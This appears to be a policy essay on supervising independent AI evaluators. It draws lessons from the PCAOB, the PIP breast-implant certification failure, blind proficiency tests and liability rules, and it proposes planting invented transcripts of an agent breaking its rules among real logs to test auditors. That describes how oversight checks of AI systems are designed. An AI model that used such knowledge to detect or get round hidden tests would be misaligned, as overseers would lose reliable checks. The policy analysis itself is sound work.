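ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers firms that certify companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It sets requirements for auditors' knowledge of AI and the time they spend on an audit. It builds on general rules for certifiers, which bar a firm from certifying a company's management system for at least two years after advising the company on it. The certificate shows that a company has policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks, but a company that does all this could still release a dangerous model.

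Some firms are trying to combine the two kinds of check. Desai, the head of an assurance firm, describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC. It pairs an examination of controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

### How the PCAOB supervises auditors

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after Enron's collapse. It is a non-profit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its five members and approves its budget and rules. Listed companies pay most of its costs through a compulsory fee based on their market value. The board therefore loses no income when it expels an auditor, whereas California's register will depend on fees from the auditors it oversees.

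Inspectors make yearly visits to firms with more than 100 listed clients and visit smaller firms at least every three years. They pick parts of particular audits, mostly risky ones, then read the files and question the staff. The board can fine firms, bar individuals and revoke registrations. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest penalty so far, after hundreds of staff had shared answers to training exams.

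Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate for the American firms of the Big Four fell from 26% to 20%. Such a deficiency means that auditors signed their opinion without enough evidence, but the client's accounts may still have been correct. The rates overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors choose audits that are more likely to have problems. Even so, poor audits are still not rare after more than two decades of inspection.

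Some evidence suggests that the possibility of inspection makes auditors more careful. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some of the auditors' governments admitted PCAOB inspectors, while others, including China's at the time, kept them out. Auditors who could face inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls, though their countries differed in other ways too.

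Inspections have to be hard to predict. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, then improved the files before the inspectors arrived. It paid $50 million to settle with the SEC in 2019. Inspectors also need to act on what they find. In 2024, the SEC permanently barred the audit firm BF Borgers over a fraud that affected more than 1,500 company filings. PCAOB inspectors had already found serious problems in its audits, but the firm had kept its registration and clients.

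The board's political position has weakened. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to merge it into the SEC, but Senate rules kept the proposal out of the final budget law. The SEC pushed out the board's chair the same year. The board's budget for 2027 is $350 million, down from about $400 million in 2025 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In June 2026, the board proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). That month, its new chair outlined plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). By August, the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

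The board hasn't given up on enforcement, though. In November it created five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). Congress also wrote the inspection schedule into law, so the board can't quietly stop inspecting firms. Legislators who create a supervisor for AI evaluators should also put its inspection schedule in law, because a compulsory fee gives little protection if a hostile agency approves the budget.

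### The certifier that missed the wrong silicone

For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women received PIP implants. A British review later found that the implants ruptured about twice as often as other brands.

European law required PIP to have an outside certifier, and PIP chose and paid the German company TÜV Rheinland. Its inspectors announced each of their eight visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the paperwork for it before they arrived. TÜV Rheinland checked the company's quality system and product documents, but never had the implants tested or examined PIP's business records, which would have shown purchases of the wrong silicone. French government inspectors discovered the fraud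 in 2010. A court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

TÜV Rheinland said that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it too. The European Court of Justice partly supported this in 2017, when it ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to investigate if they saw signs that a device might break the rules. The court left compensation largely to national law.

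French courts disagreed for years. A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the appeal court's decision in 2018. A Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light. In Germany, the highest civil court rejected a patient's claim in 2017, but accepted in 2020 that a certifier could in principle owe patients damages.

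The European Union's new medical device rules, which took effect in 2021, require certifiers to make surprise visits at least once every five years and to test samples of products. Experts from the Commission and other member countries help national officials assess the certifiers. These changes address what went wrong at PIP, but manufacturers still choose and pay their certifier. The new rules also created a shortage of certifiers. Europe had around 80 for medical devices in 2012, but only about 20 were approved under the new rules when they took effect. In 2023, the EU gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates for many existing devices, partly because the certifiers couldn't keep up.

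An AI evaluator could make the same mistake as TÜV Rheinland if it read a developer's policy on monitoring its agents but didn't check the agents' logs. Whoever supervises the evaluator should also check more than its paperwork.

### Testing the evaluators

The most direct check is re-performance: repeating all or part of an evaluation, with the same access the evaluator had, to see whether the conclusion holds. The threat of repeat measurements helped make Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful. Re-performance may be easier in AI than in accounting, because inspectors can run the same questions on the same model as often as they like. But the developer has to keep the old version and give inspectors that access. A rule could require both for two years after each audit.

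Re-performance would repeat any mistake in the evaluator's method. To catch such mistakes, a supervisor can give evaluators a problem whose answer it already knows. Laboratories often do this openly in proficiency tests, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest similar tests for AI evaluators. But people who know they are taking a test may work more carefully than usual.

The Houston Forensic Science Center tests its analysts by hiding mock cases among real ones. Staff in its quality division prepare evidence, such as drug samples or fingerprints, and submit it as though it came from the police. Callan Hundl and colleagues (2020) reported that staff had submitted 973 of these blind cases by the end of 2018. Analysts had completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. A laboratory can therefore run such a programme without its analysts recognising most of the tests, but these figures don't measure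 the analysts' accuracy.

Investigators can also test the people who grant approval. In 2010, the US Government Accountability Office reported that it had invented four companies and applied for the Energy Star label, which is meant to identify energy-saving products, for 20 fake products. Officials approved 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. They rejected two, and the investigators withdrew the other three when they got no reply. The government then began requiring independent laboratory tests before granting the label. A fake audit firm with a convincing website and a well-written operating procedure might get onto California's register just as easily.

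A supervisor could test an evaluator of frontier AI by hiding problems inside a real audit with the developer's help. Fake clients won't work, because evaluators know every leading developer. The supervisor might, for example, add ten invented transcripts of an agent breaking its rules to thousands of real ones. Only one or two people at the developer should know, since anyone else might warn the evaluator. Somebody must also reveal the test before the evaluator publishes its report or warns a supposed victim.

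If the evaluator found seven of the ten hidden transcripts, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 89%. One such test could expose an evaluator that found nothing, but it couldn't reliably rank two competent ones. If the supervisor hid ten transcripts in each of six audits and the evaluator found 42 of the 60, the range would narrow to about 57–80%.

### How much work to inspect

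Suppose 5% of an evaluator's files are seriously defective. An inspector who picks 20 at random from a large number has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one defective file. Raising the chance to 95% takes 59 files. Finding no defects in 20 files is weak reassurance, because that result would still be plausible if as many as 14% of all the files were defective.

Sampling works for thousands of test logs, but there may be only a dozen audits of frontier developers each year. If one of the 12 is bad, an inspector who picks three at random has a 25% chance of choosing it. Even picking 11 would give only a 92% chance. The supervisor should therefore look at part of every audit.

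Suppose each audit has ten components, such as a test of biological knowledge or a review of security, and the bad audit has serious defects in three of them. If the supervisor fully repeats a fifth of the audits, it has about a 20% chance of choosing the bad one. If it repeats two random components of every audit, it does the same amount of work but has a 53% chance of selecting at least one defective component. Evaluators shouldn't know in advance which components the supervisor will choose.

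### From correction to removal

Removing a bad evaluator is harder when there are few others. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four giant accounting firms were left, and regulators have worried ever since about losing another. If only three organisations can test whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons, a supervisor may keep a poor one for fear of being left with two. Sanctions short of removal make it easier for the supervisor to act early.

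If inspectors found that an evaluator had left failed runs out of a report, the supervisor could give it 30 days to correct the report and explain the omission. If they found the same problem in its next audit, the supervisor could stop it from taking new clients and have another evaluator check its current work. After a third case within two years, the supervisor could revoke its licence. Fabricated results would justify immediate suspension, followed by a hearing within a few weeks. The supervisor should also be able to bar the person responsible, so that they can't simply move to another firm.

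Customers may still rely on past reports, so the supervisor could also mark as under review every report that the same team signed, then repeat the most important tests. It should normally publish its findings about the evaluator. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This encourages firms to cooperate, but it leaves clients unaware of the problems while they decide whom to hire. An AI supervisor could publish the criticism with the evaluator's reply, and leave out only details that would help an attacker.

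### Should evaluators pay for their mistakes?

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft in Congress from June 2026, would give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. An evaluator that approved a model without reading the logs would be immune if it had only been careless. Under such a rule, the women with PIP implants could have sued TÜV Rheinland only for deliberate wrongdoing.

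The proposal does respond to a real problem, though. Fathom argues that open-ended liability discourages people from becoming evaluators and gives insurers little basis for covering them. Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, so it has an interest in the market's growth, but the arithmetic supports its concern. If a $1 million audit carried a one-in-1,000 chance of a $500 million claim, the expected cost would be $500,000, half the fee. A $20 million cap on liability would reduce that to $20,000.

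Germany takes a middle course by capping auditors' liability. After the Wirecard scandal, it raised the cap for careless audits of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. An AI law could limit evaluators' liability in a similar way and require them to carry insurance up to the cap. Brundage and colleagues would make legal protection depend on whether the auditor followed established best practices. This would give auditors a reason to follow them, but few such practices are settled yet.

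Legislators have also considered protecting the companies that evaluators approve. An early version of SB 813 would have made courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An injured person would have had to overcome that presumption. The final law treats an audit that followed a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

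Connecticut's benefit is narrower. A verified company can use its verification as evidence when a private person sues over injury or property damage, but only if the case concerns a risk within the approved scope. It can't use the verification against the Attorney General or a state agency. The company also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction, as the legislature's research office, OLR (2026), reads the law.

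These benefits give developers a reason to volunteer for checks. They also make a lenient evaluator more valuable, because its approval might help in court. Connecticut's approach is safer than a presumption of reasonable care, since a jury can still decide that the verification was worthless. The injured person's lawyers should be able to see the evidence behind the verification.

### Does auditing become a ritual?

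Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often check an organisation's system of controls instead of its work. The organisation learns to produce the records auditors want, and everyone feels reassured. When an audit fails, the usual response is to demand more auditing. The PIP case fits this description well. TÜV Rheinland approved a quality system while the factory used the wrong silicone, and Europe responded with stricter audits.

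Brundage and colleagues share some of this worry and warn that frontier AI audits could become "a checkbox exercise". The danger is greatest where a supervisor only reads documents, as California's agency might. But Gujarat's plants polluted less after the researchers changed how auditors worked, so auditing can affect more than paperwork. Surprise visits, repeated tests and planted problems make it harder to pass an audit just by keeping tidy records.

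A licence or label can also lead customers to trust its holder too much. Two of the Government Accountability Office's invented companies received purchase requests from real businesses that had seen them listed as Energy Star partners. California will publish a statement that its criteria aren't an endorsement of any AI system, but few customers will visit the agency's website to read it. It would be better for the certificate itself to state its limits, including which model version it covers, the assurance level and anything the evaluator couldn't check.

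### Newcomers and critics

Licensing can protect established firms without making the work better. In 2015, the White House reviewed research on licences for American occupations and found that stricter rules were associated with better quality in only two of 12 studies. SB 813 requires the state to consult engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers have useful knowledge, but they might favour criteria that suit their companies' current evaluators.

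The evidence from auditing is more encouraging. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after Congress tightened the rules in 2002. Those that left had generally done worse work than those that stayed, so clients probably benefited. But accounting had thousands of auditors to spare. If strict rules drove out three of the few organisations able to test frontier models, the remaining ones might be better, but there could be too few of them to check each other.

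A supervisor could reduce this risk with provisional licences. A new evaluator might do two audits alongside an experienced one, then qualify to work alone if it did well on planted-problem tests. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would help small organisations, and a levy on developers could cover the remaining costs.

Critics need a different protection, because AB 1405 bans any unregistered "person" from conducting a covered audit, even though it defines an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party. A university team that investigates a developer's controls on its own initiative might wonder whether it is breaking the law. The agency could settle this by stating that only audits meant to satisfy a legal requirement need a registered auditor, and that anyone may test a public model and publish the results. Evaluators who are refused a licence should get written reasons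 and be able to appeal to someone outside the supervising body. Otherwise, officials could declare an evaluator unqualified because they disliked its alarming report.
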